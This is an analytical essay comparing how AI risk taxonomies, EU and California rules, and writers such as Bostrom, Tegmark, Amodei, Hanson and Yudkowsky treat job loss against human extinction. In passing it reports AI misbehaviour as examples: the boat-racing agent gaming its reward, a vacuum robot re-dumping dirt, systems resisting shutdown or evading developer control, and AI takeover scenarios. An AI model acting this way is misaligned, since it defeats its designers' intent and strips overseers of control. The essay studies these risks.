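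Extinction falls mainly under autonomy. Amodei doubts the argument that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because he thinks it assumes a machine with a single fixed goal, while real models have turned out to be psychologically messier. He worries that this messiness could itself cause dangerous behavior, for example if an AI system concluded that it was in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. He doesn't think such failures are inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considers them a real risk.

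His fourth category covers both kinds of technological unemployment. His best-known prediction, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, describes partial displacement. His reasons for expecting trouble afterwards point towards full substitution. He writes that AI is coming to match people's general cognitive abilities, so it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear, and he calls it a "general labor substitute for humans".

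Amodei's security risks and his economic risk overlap more than the order in which he discusses them suggests. He names AI companies among the actors that might seize power, and he lists concentration of economic power as one of two problems under economic disruption. A company that earned most of the world's income by replacing human workers would fit both categories. His position at Anthropic also gives readers a reason for caution, since forecasts of vast disruption advertise how powerful its product is, although they could equally invite regulation that the company would have to pay for.

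### How the law sorts

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a phrase it uses differently from the schemes above. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition the harm comes from a powerful model, whereas in the International AI Safety Report it comes from widespread use.

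Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice. Its drafting chairs, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The safety chapter of the final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
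- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess these four risks and are also expected to look for others. Job loss is not among the four, but it could count as one of the others, because companies must consider risks to "society as a whole". The examples of such risks include "economic security" and concentration of power, but none mentions employment. The text would support a company's decision to assess its model's effect on jobs, but a company could probably also defend a decision not to.

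The code also lists six features that make a risk more clearly systemic. Mass unemployment would have several of them. It would grow with models' capabilities and number of users, it could set off other crises, and it might be hard to reverse. It might or might not happen quickly. It lacks the sixth feature, that a few actors or events can trigger disproportionate harm, because it takes a great many employers to cause it. Loss of control could have all six.

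The drafting history may help explain why employment stayed in the background. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five selected risks, the fifth being large-scale illegal discrimination, and a longer set of additional risks that included "economic stability". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin observes that the drafters "seesawed" over what counted as systemic. The second draft's criteria included that major international frameworks had to recognise the risk and that model developers had to be able to assess it meaningfully.

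Job loss meets the recognition criterion well but the assessment criterion badly. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it can't test how many accountants will be out of work in three years, because that depends on what accountancy firms do, how much more advice clients buy when it gets cheaper, and what rival models can do. This is an inference about the drafters' reasons, since they did not explicitly apply the criteria to employment and their note on the changes to the list does not mention employment.

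The code's incident-reporting rules depend on similar judgements. A company must report within days if its model is involved in a death, a serious cybersecurity breach, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental-rights law. Somebody can date and investigate each of these events. A thousand redundancies would not trigger a report unless they led to one of the listed harms.

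California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a firmer boundary with numerical thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

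Labour effects are outside this definition because unemployment builds up through many employers' decisions rather than in a single incident, and replacing a worker is not on the list of conduct. The omission doesn't necessarily mean legislators thought job loss less important, since they can write separate laws about dismissals and benefits. Extinction would meet the definition if it resulted from the listed conduct, but the statute does not set it apart. An accident that injured 51 people and one that killed everybody would both be catastrophic. The definition doesn't use Bostrom's distinction between harms that humanity can recover from and harms that it can't, although the EU code lists irreversibility among its six features.

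The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Sorting principle | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Who causes the harm, whether intentionally, and when | Varies with the source's wording | Varies with the route |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy | Type of hazard or harm | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | No category of its own; mostly AI system safety or malicious actors |
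| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Cause, with severity as a second dimension | Systemic by cause, catastrophic by severity | Top level of severity, from any cause |
| Center for AI Safety | Source of catastrophe | AI race | AI race, rogue AIs and potentially the others |
| Bengio and colleagues | Cause | Systemic risks | No category of its own; loss of control is under malfunctions |
| Amodei | Type of threat | Economic disruption | Mainly autonomy risks |
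| EU code of practice | Specified risks from the most advanced models | Not specified; could enter through "economic security" | Not named; loss of control is specified |
| California's SB 53 | Size of harm and the model's conduct in one incident | Outside the definition | Inside if it follows from listed conduct, but not distinguished |

The word "systemic" causes the most confusion. The International AI Safety Report classifies job loss as a systemic risk but not loss of control, whereas the EU code treats loss of control as systemic and doesn't include job loss on its specified list. Two officials who agree that governments should put systemic risks first could therefore have almost opposite priorities.

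### Why cause and severity are separate axes

Knowing what causes an AI risk is not enough to determine how severe it is, or vice versa. The examples below are illustrative and are organized by the three causes in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

| Cause | Limited harm | Catastrophe with recovery | Existential outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraudster clones a relative's voice | Terrorists release a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions | A pathogen leaves no survivors |
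| Misalignment | A program trained to race boats circles to collect points instead of finishing | A system disables power grids before engineers stop it | A system takes control and people never regain it |
| Systemic | AI takes over routine translation work (partial displacement) | Full substitution leaves most families without an income until governments redistribute wealth | Full substitution permanently removes people's influence over the economy and the state |

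The Center for AI Safety uses the boat race, a real case, to show how a system can pursue a measurable target at the expense of what its designers wanted. Bostrom's story of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator involves the same kind of fault. The outcomes differ because of how capable each system is and whether anyone can stop it.

The bottom row matters most for job loss. Both of its right-hand cells begin with full substitution, but they differ in whether people without wages keep enough political power to claim a share of the output and to change course later. If they don't, the result may be what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their contribution. The "systemic" category doesn't specify severity, so placing unemployment there leaves open which of these cells it will end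 up in and doesn't imply that it is milder than rogue AI.

The axes are separate but can still be correlated. One could fairly argue that systemic harms are usually less severe because they arrive slowly and leave time to respond, while a hostile superintelligence might allow no second attempt. That would be a good reason to expect most systemic risks to fall in the first two columns. Some could still belong in the third, because slow changes can also be hard to reverse once people and institutions have adapted to them.

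The two axes together are not enough to decide what to work on, because neither includes probability. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein judges each risk by its probability, its severity, its effect on society's ability to handle later risks, and whether his own skills especially equip him to make a difference to it. He lists both massive job loss and loss of human control among his top fears, and expects many of these problems to arrive at once. He thinks AI will do most jobs that people now do and that massive unemployment is a likely result. He considers catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence improbable but potentially very severe, and suspects that it is a popular concern among technical researchers because it is the one AI risk that seems solvable by thinking hard.

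## Where Bostrom and Tegmark place job loss and extinction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), two of the best-known books on advanced AI, both discuss unemployment as well as human extinction. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. Neither book treats job loss as an early stage of extinction, though someone who knew them only from headlines might think so. Miles Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, his review of Bostrom's book, that mischaracterisations of its ideas were common.

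Whether it is fair to say that Bostrom and Tegmark blend job loss with extinction depends on the kind of job loss. Both treat partial displacement as an ordinary economic problem, clearly separate from extinction. Full substitution is harder to separate, because both expect it to come from machines that match or exceed people at nearly everything, and those machines could also threaten human survival.

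### Bostrom on ordinary automation

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world benefits when AI developers publish their code, methods and findings. He discussed jobs among the short- and medium-term effects, which he assessed separately from the long-term ones. He defined the medium term as a period long enough for researchers to make significant discoveries and turn them into practical applications.

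He acknowledged the fear that AI would disrupt labour markets and make some workers less employable, which is partial displacement. But he doubted that AI posed any distinctive problem here, since much technological change reduces demand for some kind of labour. His precedent was the Industrial Revolution, which at first imposed great burdens on much of the population. After governments had introduced new social policies and economies had grown at unprecedented rates, people were healthier, better fed and longer-lived. He argued that if AI in the near and medium term continues that trend, the economic gains should greatly outweigh any harm to workers. Anyone who disagreed, he added, would seem committed to the Luddite view that perhaps most current technological developments do more harm than good.

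Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on that "if". He offered continuity with past automation only as a first approximation, and past automation is a poor guide to what would happen if machines fully replaced human labor. His conclusion is also about totals, and total gains can exceed total losses while the people who lose get nothing. The precedent he cites also includes new social policies, so growth alone did not rescue the early industrial workers.

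For the long term, Bostrom named two "paramount problems". The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions AI empowers use it for the common good. Neither is about employment. Openness looks much worse for these problems than it does in the near term, when publishing research spreads useful tools cheaply and might even reduce inequality a little, since anyone can use free software. In the long term, it could produce a very close race to build superintelligence. If a safety measure takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one with close rivals might lose the lead to a less careful developer. The same policy could therefore be good for consumers and bad for human survival. Bostrom could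 reach that conclusion because he assessed near-term and long-term effects separately.

The long-term part of the paper discusses work again, but there the workers are machines. An employer could keep copying a digital worker until the revenue from one more copy, working as hard as possible, only just covered its electricity and hardware. If a country passed laws to protect digital workers, the work might move abroad. Bostrom worries here that the digital workers themselves might suffer. He had described what such copying could do to human wages three years earlier, in *Superintelligence*.

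### Worlds without human wages

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether existential catastrophe is the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He discusses wages and unemployment in chapter 11, which covers "multipolar scenarios", where no single agent takes over the world.

When the book came out, Bostrom explained the difference in an interview with the journalist Alice Robb, *This Is What It Will Look Like When Robots Take All Our Jobs* (2014). He said that a large part of his worry concerned one AI system becoming powerful enough to shape the future according to its goals. If its goal was to make as many paper clips as possible, the future would contain a lot of paper clips and no humans. A world with many AI systems raised "a very different set of concerns", to do with economic competition. Raising and training a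 human worker takes decades, but an employer could copy a software worker in minutes. Competition among the copies would push wages down to the cost of running one, which might be a penny an hour because software needs no food or housing. People could then no longer earn a living.

Bostrom made a similar point about the film *Her*, in which software clever enough to be a person's companion seems to do nothing else. In reality, he told Robb, employers would copy such software to do all the legal work, journalism and medicine, causing massive unemployment.

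The book illustrates the change with horses, in a passage that the blog Afflictor reprints. Carriages and ploughs at first complemented horses by making them more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers. Bostrom accepts that technology has on the whole complemented human labour and raised average wages, but he argues that a complement can later become a substitute. If demand for human labour fell far enough, he writes, workers would face "not merely wage cuts, demotions, or the need for retraining, but starvation and death".

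Bostrom doesn't use the terms partial displacement and full substitution, but that sentence marks the difference between them. Partial displacement usually leads to wage cuts and retraining. Starvation becomes a widespread risk only under full substitution, and then only for people with no other income.

People still keep some horses, a few for police work but most because they like riding and racing them. They might likewise go on paying for human artists, athletes or leaders. A concert audience, for example, might want a performer who really experiences the music. Bostrom doesn't put much trust in this kind of demand. He points out that nobody has yet built a complete substitute for a horse, and that a cheap mechanical one with the same feel, smell and behaviour would probably reduce demand for real horses further. Machine performers might have experiences too. On this reasoning, the niche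 left for humans could be smaller than the one left for horses.

Bostrom comes closest to merging job loss with extinction in the same passage, where he asks whether the human population could collapse as the horse population did. Under his definition of existential risk, mass starvation would qualify if it killed everyone or permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. But unlike in the paper-clip story, no AI system would have to escape control or pursue the wrong goal. People who owned nothing could starve even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

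Whether they starved would depend on law and ownership. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the conditions behind the forecast as the rapid introduction of cheap substitutes for people, little regulation, and strong protection of property. Total income would be very large, and all of it would go to owners of capital, which includes AI. They could become very wealthy, while everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom adds that if redistribution gave every new person or digital mind resources from a common pool, the groups that multiplied fastest would keep growing until resources ran short. Giving newcomers their share out of their parents' wealth would avoid this.

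*Superintelligence 17* also includes a dissent from the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always complement somebody. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and to employ others in roles such as therapist, persuader and motivational coach. He therefore doubts that machines will fully replace human workers, because he assumes customers will still want a person for some kinds of work. *Superintelligence 18* accepts more of Bostrom's premises but disputes his conclusion, arguing that people would do quite well if they had some capital, kept most of it from thieves and swindlers, and their population did not grow too fast. That may be right for people who start with capital, but the horse comparison is about the many people who own very little apart from their ability to work.

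### Full substitution as a starting assumption

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that cheap machines can do almost all human work, including scientific research, except work that customers specifically want a person to do. They don't claim this will happen, but ask how it should change the priorities of governments and others, whatever their politics. In such a world, someone who cares a great deal about economic equality and someone who barely cares about it might both have reason to give it more weight or think about it differently. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points.

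The resulting policy goals fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Human extinction is under efficiency, which covers protecting or increasing the total available to everyone, because extinction would leave nothing to share. Bostrom and his coauthors argue that the danger from superintelligence is plausibly not very small, and that a good policy would therefore devote a lot of high-quality effort to AI safety.

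Lost wages come under allocation, which concerns who gets what. Wage income has always been more evenly spread than income from capital, so if AI replaced labour, more income would go to owners of capital and inequality would widen, other things being equal. But Bostrom and colleagues think the remedy could be surprisingly cheap. They imagine using 5% of world output to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare and other services. The world economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. At that pace, six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy might double every year or even every month once human-level machine minds exist.

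In a world that rich, an extremely wealthy state might transform everyone else's life by giving away 0.1% of its income, so the difference between 0.1% and nothing could matter far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this principle "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity. It is a much more hopeful picture of full substitution than the comparison with horses, but it depends on someone choosing to give. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support and keep a larger share of national output for itself. Rulers in that position would have less reason to be even slightly generous.

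The paper does connect extinction with income in one argument, about "risk externalities". Superintelligence would expose everyone alive to danger, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she receive some of the benefits if all goes well. On this argument, the risk of extinction is a reason to share AI's wealth with everyone, employed or not. The argument doesn't depend on job loss making extinction more likely.

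In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where people have come through the transition to advanced AI safely and divided the wealth tolerably well. Nobody needs to work, and the remaining question is what would give people's lives meaning when machines can do everything better. This resembles the "ikigai" worry in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

Over ten years, Bostrom described full substitution as a route to starvation, a problem of fair shares and a problem of purpose. These descriptions are consistent because each assumes a different answer to who gets the income. He quite firmly separates partial displacement from existential risk, but the same can't be said of full substitution, where he distinguishes only the ways things could go wrong.

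The 2017 paper says that growth should outweigh the harm to workers, while the 2014 chapter says that the trend behind this expectation can reverse. The two claims are consistent because the first covers only AI in the near and medium term. But neither passage explains how a worker could tell that the medium term is over, so the boundary between the two kinds of job loss is unclear.

### Tegmark's near future

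Tegmark had addressed jobs by 2015, when *AI Magazine* published the research agenda *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The three drafted it with help from people who had attended a conference that year, and it was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

The agenda divides research into short-term and long-term priorities, and unemployment and inequality appear only in the short-term part. The questions there include which jobs AI will automate and in what order, how different groups' wages will change, and which policies would help, from apprenticeships and infrastructure projects to a basic income. The agenda also warns that unemployment is not the same as leisure, because it is linked to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation.

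Control, by contrast, appears in both parts. In the short term it means keeping a person meaningfully in charge of a self-driving car or a weapon. In the long term it means designing very capable systems that won't try to avoid being shut down or given a new task. Verification, security and what the agenda calls validity also appear in both parts. Validity means that a system that meets its specification should not also do something unwanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible might keep dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. The same kind of mistake in a more powerful system could do much more harm.

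Russell and colleagues treat today's safety problems as continuous with those of superintelligence, but they discuss economic problems only in the short-term part. This is strange, because the long-term part is about systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and such systems would presumably take a great many jobs. The three come closest to discussing machines replacing human workers entirely when they ask, in the short-term part, whether groups who don't need to work flourish, such as ancient aristocrats and present-day citizens of Qatar. They say their lists are not exhaustive, so the gap may not mean much. Still, the paper keeps job loss separate from extinction, if anything so separate that neither part deals directly with the full replacement of workers.

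Tegmark (2017) used a similar arrangement in *Life 3.0*. The third chapter, on the near future, has a section called "Jobs and Wages" and also covers software bugs, laws and weapons. *Nature*'s review of the book, *Artificial intelligence* (2017), likewise lists dramatic reductions in employment among the near-term risks, along with an arms race in autonomous weapons. It notes that AI researchers almost unanimously condemned machines that choose whom to kill but disagreed about work.

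Tegmark also uses horses, imagining two of them discussing the internal combustion engine in 1900. One predicts new jobs for horses because there have always been new jobs before. The joke is aimed at people who infer from earlier automation that workers will always find other work. So it is an argument about full substitution, though it appears in a discussion of near-term risks.

Tegmark's book opens with a story that links paid work to world domination. Hanson retells it in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. A small team sets an AI system to improving itself. Within hours it can do half the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and within days it makes money from animated films. Over the following months it takes over the news media, education and finally the world. The system funds its rise partly by doing work that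 people would otherwise do. But its human controllers keep control of it throughout, so the story is about a few people seizing power, not about extinction.

Tegmark said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which Tucker Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*, that there had been a lot of talk about AI disrupting the job market and enabling new weapons. Few scientists, he said, talked seriously about "the elephant in the room", what would happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Asked whether people should focus on near-term or long-term risks, he answered that they should obviously focus on both. He argued that nobody can hope to build a trustworthy superintelligence before they can build a laptop that doesn't crash, and that work on today's systems trains the researchers who will be needed later.

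These are good reasons for studying reliability and security now, but they don't extend to employment. Helping accountants retrain doesn't produce safety researchers or knowledge about how to control a superintelligence. Tegmark's case for caring about both horizons is therefore a case for linking two kinds of technical safety work. Linking job loss with extinction would need a different argument.

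Later in the interview that Davey published, Tegmark gave what he called a "short-term view" of a world where machines can do all our jobs. He said the first challenge would be to distribute the wealth. If everyone got a share, perhaps through taxation, people would have something like a lifelong holiday, but if one owner of all the AI shared nothing, there would be mass starvation. The next challenge would be finding meaning. Tegmark noted that some medieval princes had all the money they needed and destroyed themselves with opium, though he took comfort from the fact that children seem perfectly happy without jobs.

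Bostrom and Tegmark both name starvation as the worst case and sharing as the remedy, and both think the question of purpose remains after that. But Tegmark called full substitution a short-term matter, while Bostrom discusses it as part of the transition to superintelligence. They disagree only about the label, which is more evidence that time labels sort this risk poorly.

In another 2017 interview, The Verge's *A physicist on why AI safety is ‘the most important conversation of our time’*, the interviewer suggested to Tegmark that he was not focused on near-term questions such as automation's effect on jobs. He replied that the constant discussion of automation made people forget the need "to also look at what comes next". He was complaining about the balance of the conversation, and he didn't say that job loss was unimportant. He did rank AI above climate change, because superhuman AI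 could arrive within decades and, if it went well, could help solve other problems.

### The Future of Life Institute's public statements

The two risks appear side by side more often in the Institute's campaigns than in Tegmark's book. In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation.

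The question about jobs concerns all jobs, meaning full substitution. The sequence of questions does not imply that losing jobs leads to losing control, but proposing a pause as the remedy for both makes the two risks look more alike than they are. A pause might well give safety researchers time to work on control. It is less clear what six months would do about the end of paid work, unless governments used the time to plan for it.

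In May 2024, around the time of an international AI summit in Seoul, Tegmark complained that broader safety agendas, covering issues such as privacy and job market disruption, were distracting governments from the risk of extinction. He blamed industry lobbying.

In October 2025 the Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement lists its reasons in one sentence, ranging from people's economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom, dignity and control, to national security risks and possible human extinction.

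The 2025 statement is mostly consistent with Tegmark's complaint of the year before, because the two concern different kinds of job loss. The agendas he criticised in 2024 covered the effects of AI in general, including partial displacement. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, and "economic obsolescence" is a fair description of full substitution. Every item on the statement's list would come from the same machines, so a ban would address them all.

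The charge of blending still has more force here than anywhere else in Tegmark's work. The petition's single sentence doesn't indicate how much worse or less likely one risk is than another. Readers could reasonably take obsolescence and extinction for two points on one scale, although people can recover from losing their wages if somebody shares the proceeds, and cannot recover from extinction. The wording is sensible for a petition, which has to be short and can attract people with very different worries by listing many risks. For the same reasons, it should not be treated as a considered view of how the risks relate.

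### Critics of the two books

In his Overcoming Bias review of *Life 3.0*, Hanson objects to what he sees as the book's central scenario, in which one AI system goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman in days and ends up in control of the Earth. He replies that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. People become capable largely by learning particular skills, and students are notoriously bad at applying what they learn in one subject to another. Tegmark's scenario would require a simple general method that let a machine become good at almost anything with modest data and hardware.

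Hanson finds that Tegmark's grounds are mostly hunches. Tegmark suspects there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. He observes that a team that improved fast enough could stay ahead, but this doesn't show that any team will. He also points to a long historical trend towards coordination on a larger scale, and he thinks several competing superintelligences would probably give way to one.

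The passages Hanson quotes largely support his view that the argument is thin. They also show Tegmark acknowledging a "major controversy" over the scenario and devoting the rest of the chapter to alternatives, including slower progress and worlds with several powerful AIs. Hanson overstates the book's position when he summarizes it as saying that we probably face extinction. Nothing he quotes gives that probability, and in the interview Davey published, Tegmark called himself an optimist who thinks a good outcome will take planning.

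Hanson's criticism has a consequence for employment that he doesn't spell out. If an AI system became vastly superhuman within days, the full replacement of human workers would hardly have time to become an economic problem, because the system or whoever controlled it would already be deciding how everyone lived. If progress took decades, wages and ownership would matter a great deal, and the near-future chapter of *Life 3.0* would deserve more attention than the dramatic opening.

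Hanson's more specific complaint about jobs is that Tegmark calls a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, the simplest solution but doesn't consider which level of government would pay it, or whether that government could get hold of the assets that would still be valuable once AI did most of the work. If the profits from AI went to companies in two countries, a government anywhere else could promise its citizens a monthly payment and have very little to tax. The texts support Hanson on this point. In his podcast interview, Tegmark spoke only of some sort of system, perhaps involving taxation, and contrasted western Europe's safety nets with American resistance to them. That contrast is about willingness to share, but a country that owned none of the AI could be willing and still have little to share.

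Bostrom's book has drawn nearly the opposite criticism to mixing up job loss with extinction. *Superintelligence 17* notes how little space the book gives to worlds with many AI systems, and cautions that this probably doesn't reflect wider agreement that a single dominant system is more likely or more important. It names Hanson as perhaps the loudest defender of the view that many systems are more likely. If he is right, the wages and unemployment discussed in Bostrom's eleventh chapter belong to the more likely future. That is a fair criticism of how the book divides its space.

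## The case for keeping job loss and existential risk apart

Some writers think that discussing unemployment and extinction as a single danger does harm. Christopher Eldred (2017) argued this in a short essay, *Differentiating Among Different AI Risk Timelines and Probabilities*. He considered existential danger, mass unemployment and algorithmic bias legitimate risks, but thought they had different causes and solutions, and completely different likelihoods and timelines. Others who keep the two apart rely more on how much each could destroy and whether people could recover. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject the rest, and several are much stronger for partial displacement of workers than for full substitution.

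### Different causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) gives the fullest account of the difference in cause. Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote it when unemployment in the United States and much of Europe was still high after the 2008 financial crisis and many people blamed machines.

He answered that automation normally frees workers to make something else. Suppose 30 workers make hot dogs and buns, and a hot dog takes twice as much labour as a bun. They can make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each, provided some move from hot dogs to buns. Yudkowsky thought real economies had worked this way for centuries. Farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2% in developed countries, and the other 93% did not become unemployed.

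If displaced workers were no longer finding jobs, he reasoned, something must have broken re-employment, and automation was an unlikely cause because it was not new. He suggested instead tight monetary policy, licensing rules that keep newcomers out of trades, and benefits that shrink so quickly as poor families earn more that work hardly pays. Germany cut its unemployment rate from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after reforming its labour market, although it had twice as many robots per head as the United States.

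Extinction, in his account, would instead depend on the design of the first AI system able to improve itself, and on whether its builders had managed to make it care about people. A central bank can neither cause nor fix a flaw in that system.

Kevin Drum replied in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013) that the history is a poor guide because earlier machines did manual work and the coming ones would do cognitive work. He argued that a machine that can do anything a person can do will create more jobs only for robots. Drum was describing full substitution, while Yudkowsky's farmers illustrate partial displacement.

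Yudkowsky did consider full substitution. He thought the obvious first extrapolation was a model by Robin Hanson in which machines first raise wages and later lower them, as in Bostrom's comparison with horses. But when asked whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment, he answered with a "moderately strong 'No'". He expected a machine able to do most human work to improve itself far beyond human ability before employers had time to adopt it. Everyone would then live happily if its builders had designed it well. Otherwise it would take people apart for their atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He compared asking about jobs in that situation to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China. AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, makes a similar argument. Its article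 *Will superintelligence make a large part of humanity unemployable?* calls employment "likely beside the point" after superintelligence, because the world will then reflect whatever the AI prefers.

This part of the argument depends on a sudden leap like the one Hanson disputed in Tegmark's scenario, and it fails if machines stay near human level for long.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) objects that the two risks usually share a cause, namely AI agents that are more capable than people and want different things. She accepts that each could happen without the other. An AI system that cared about people could put them out of work without killing them, and a very capable hostile one could kill them before taking their jobs. These cases show that the risks are distinct, but not how often one would happen without the other.

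The case for separating job loss from existential risk is strong for partial displacement, which doesn't require superintelligence. For full substitution, the case rests on a narrower difference: machines could replace all workers while doing exactly as they are told, but loss of control requires machines that don't.

### Different evidence

Economists count the unemployed every month, but nobody can produce comparable figures for loss of control over AI. UN News (2026) reports a projected global unemployment rate of about 4.9% for 2026, or some 186 million people, with almost 300 million more in work but living on less than $3 a day.

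Eldred thought job loss much less uncertain than extinction because employers could already have automated many jobs with existing technology. Researchers could therefore study the obstacles directly instead of guessing at the effects of a machine that did not exist. He also proposed a test. If self-driving vehicles come into mass use and unemployment is still below 5%, that will be strong evidence that the economy resists technological unemployment. It is hard to think of a similar test for extinction, because no one would be left to observe the result if extinction occurred.

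But good statistics about the present don't settle forecasts. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes a split between the people who build AI, who expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, and the people who study labour markets, who don't. Both groups can see the same employment data, yet at least one must be badly wrong. There are no data on full substitution, so a forecaster has to reason about systems nobody has built, as people who worry about extinction do.

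Progress in AI has also overtaken Eldred's estimates. When he wrote, the most impressive system was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go but could do nothing else. He saw no sign that engineers were close to building a machine that could handle many kinds of problem, and he put superintelligence at least 40 or 50 years away. He thought mass unemployment, if it came at all, would begin between 2030 and 2040. General-purpose systems that write, program and plan have since removed the main reason for his superintelligence estimate, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI within years. The gap of decades he expected between the two risks may therefore not exist.

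The difference in evidence between job loss and existential risk has also narrowed. Researchers can now test existing systems for early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, and the International AI Safety Report uses such studies. The evidence on job loss is still far better, but mainly for partial displacement.

### Whether people could recover

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse, although it kills only another 1% of humanity, because survivors of the first could eventually rebuild. Mass unemployment leaves far more to rebuild with than Parfit's first war does. If one remedy fails, governments can try another, as they have after past recessions.

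Recovery can take a very long time, though. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Yudkowsky, wrote that the Industrial Revolution's machines came into use in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. A reader of Cowen's blog disputed this, arguing that steam power spread beyond a few industries only in the 1830s and 1840s, which would make the delay much shorter. If Cowen's dates are right, many of the weavers and labourers hurt by the change died before wages rose.

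The argument from reversibility has a weakness, which is that a society can recover from unemployment even if the people who lost their work never do. A 50-year-old who loses her last fifteen working years doesn't get them back, even if her grandchildren are prosperous. She may have a claim to help now, even when there are graver dangers elsewhere. The argument gives a good reason to take special care over extinction, but a much weaker reason to make displaced workers wait. It also doesn't apply if AI fully replaces human workers in a way that people can't reverse.

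### The argument from scale

*Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, from AISafety.info, calls unemployment "a real concern", but the site's writers concentrate on extinction because of its greater scale. They fear that a superintelligence able to outcompete many people at work might also be able to kill everyone.

A rough calculation shows how far this depends on probability. All the inputs about job loss are illustrative. The UN's figures imply that about 3.6 billion people have work. Suppose that 20% of them, or 720 million, lose their work for ten years, a severe case of partial displacement. Suppose also that each of those years costs a worker 0.3 of a good year, through poverty, ill health and isolation. The total loss is

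0.2 × 3.6 billion × 10 × 0.3 ≈ 2.2 billion years of good life.

Extinction would take all the remaining years of 8.2 billion people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average at 40 years, by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. The loss is then

8.2 billion × 40 = 328 billion years.

Extinction would destroy about 150 times as much as the job loss. If the job loss were certain, the two expected losses would be equal at an extinction probability of about 0.7% (2.2 ÷ 328). This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and different assumptions would change the threshold a lot.

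| Assumptions | Loss from unemployment (years of good life) | Loss from extinction (years of good life) | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.2 billion | 328 billion | 0.7% |
| Work lost for three years, each costing 0.1 of a good year | 0.2 billion | 328 billion | 0.07% |
| Two relatives suffer as much as each worker | 6.5 billion | 328 billion | 2% |
| Full substitution costs everyone alive 0.3 of every remaining year | 98 billion | 328 billion | 30% |
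| Future people count, with a 20% extinction risk every century | 2.2 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.05% |
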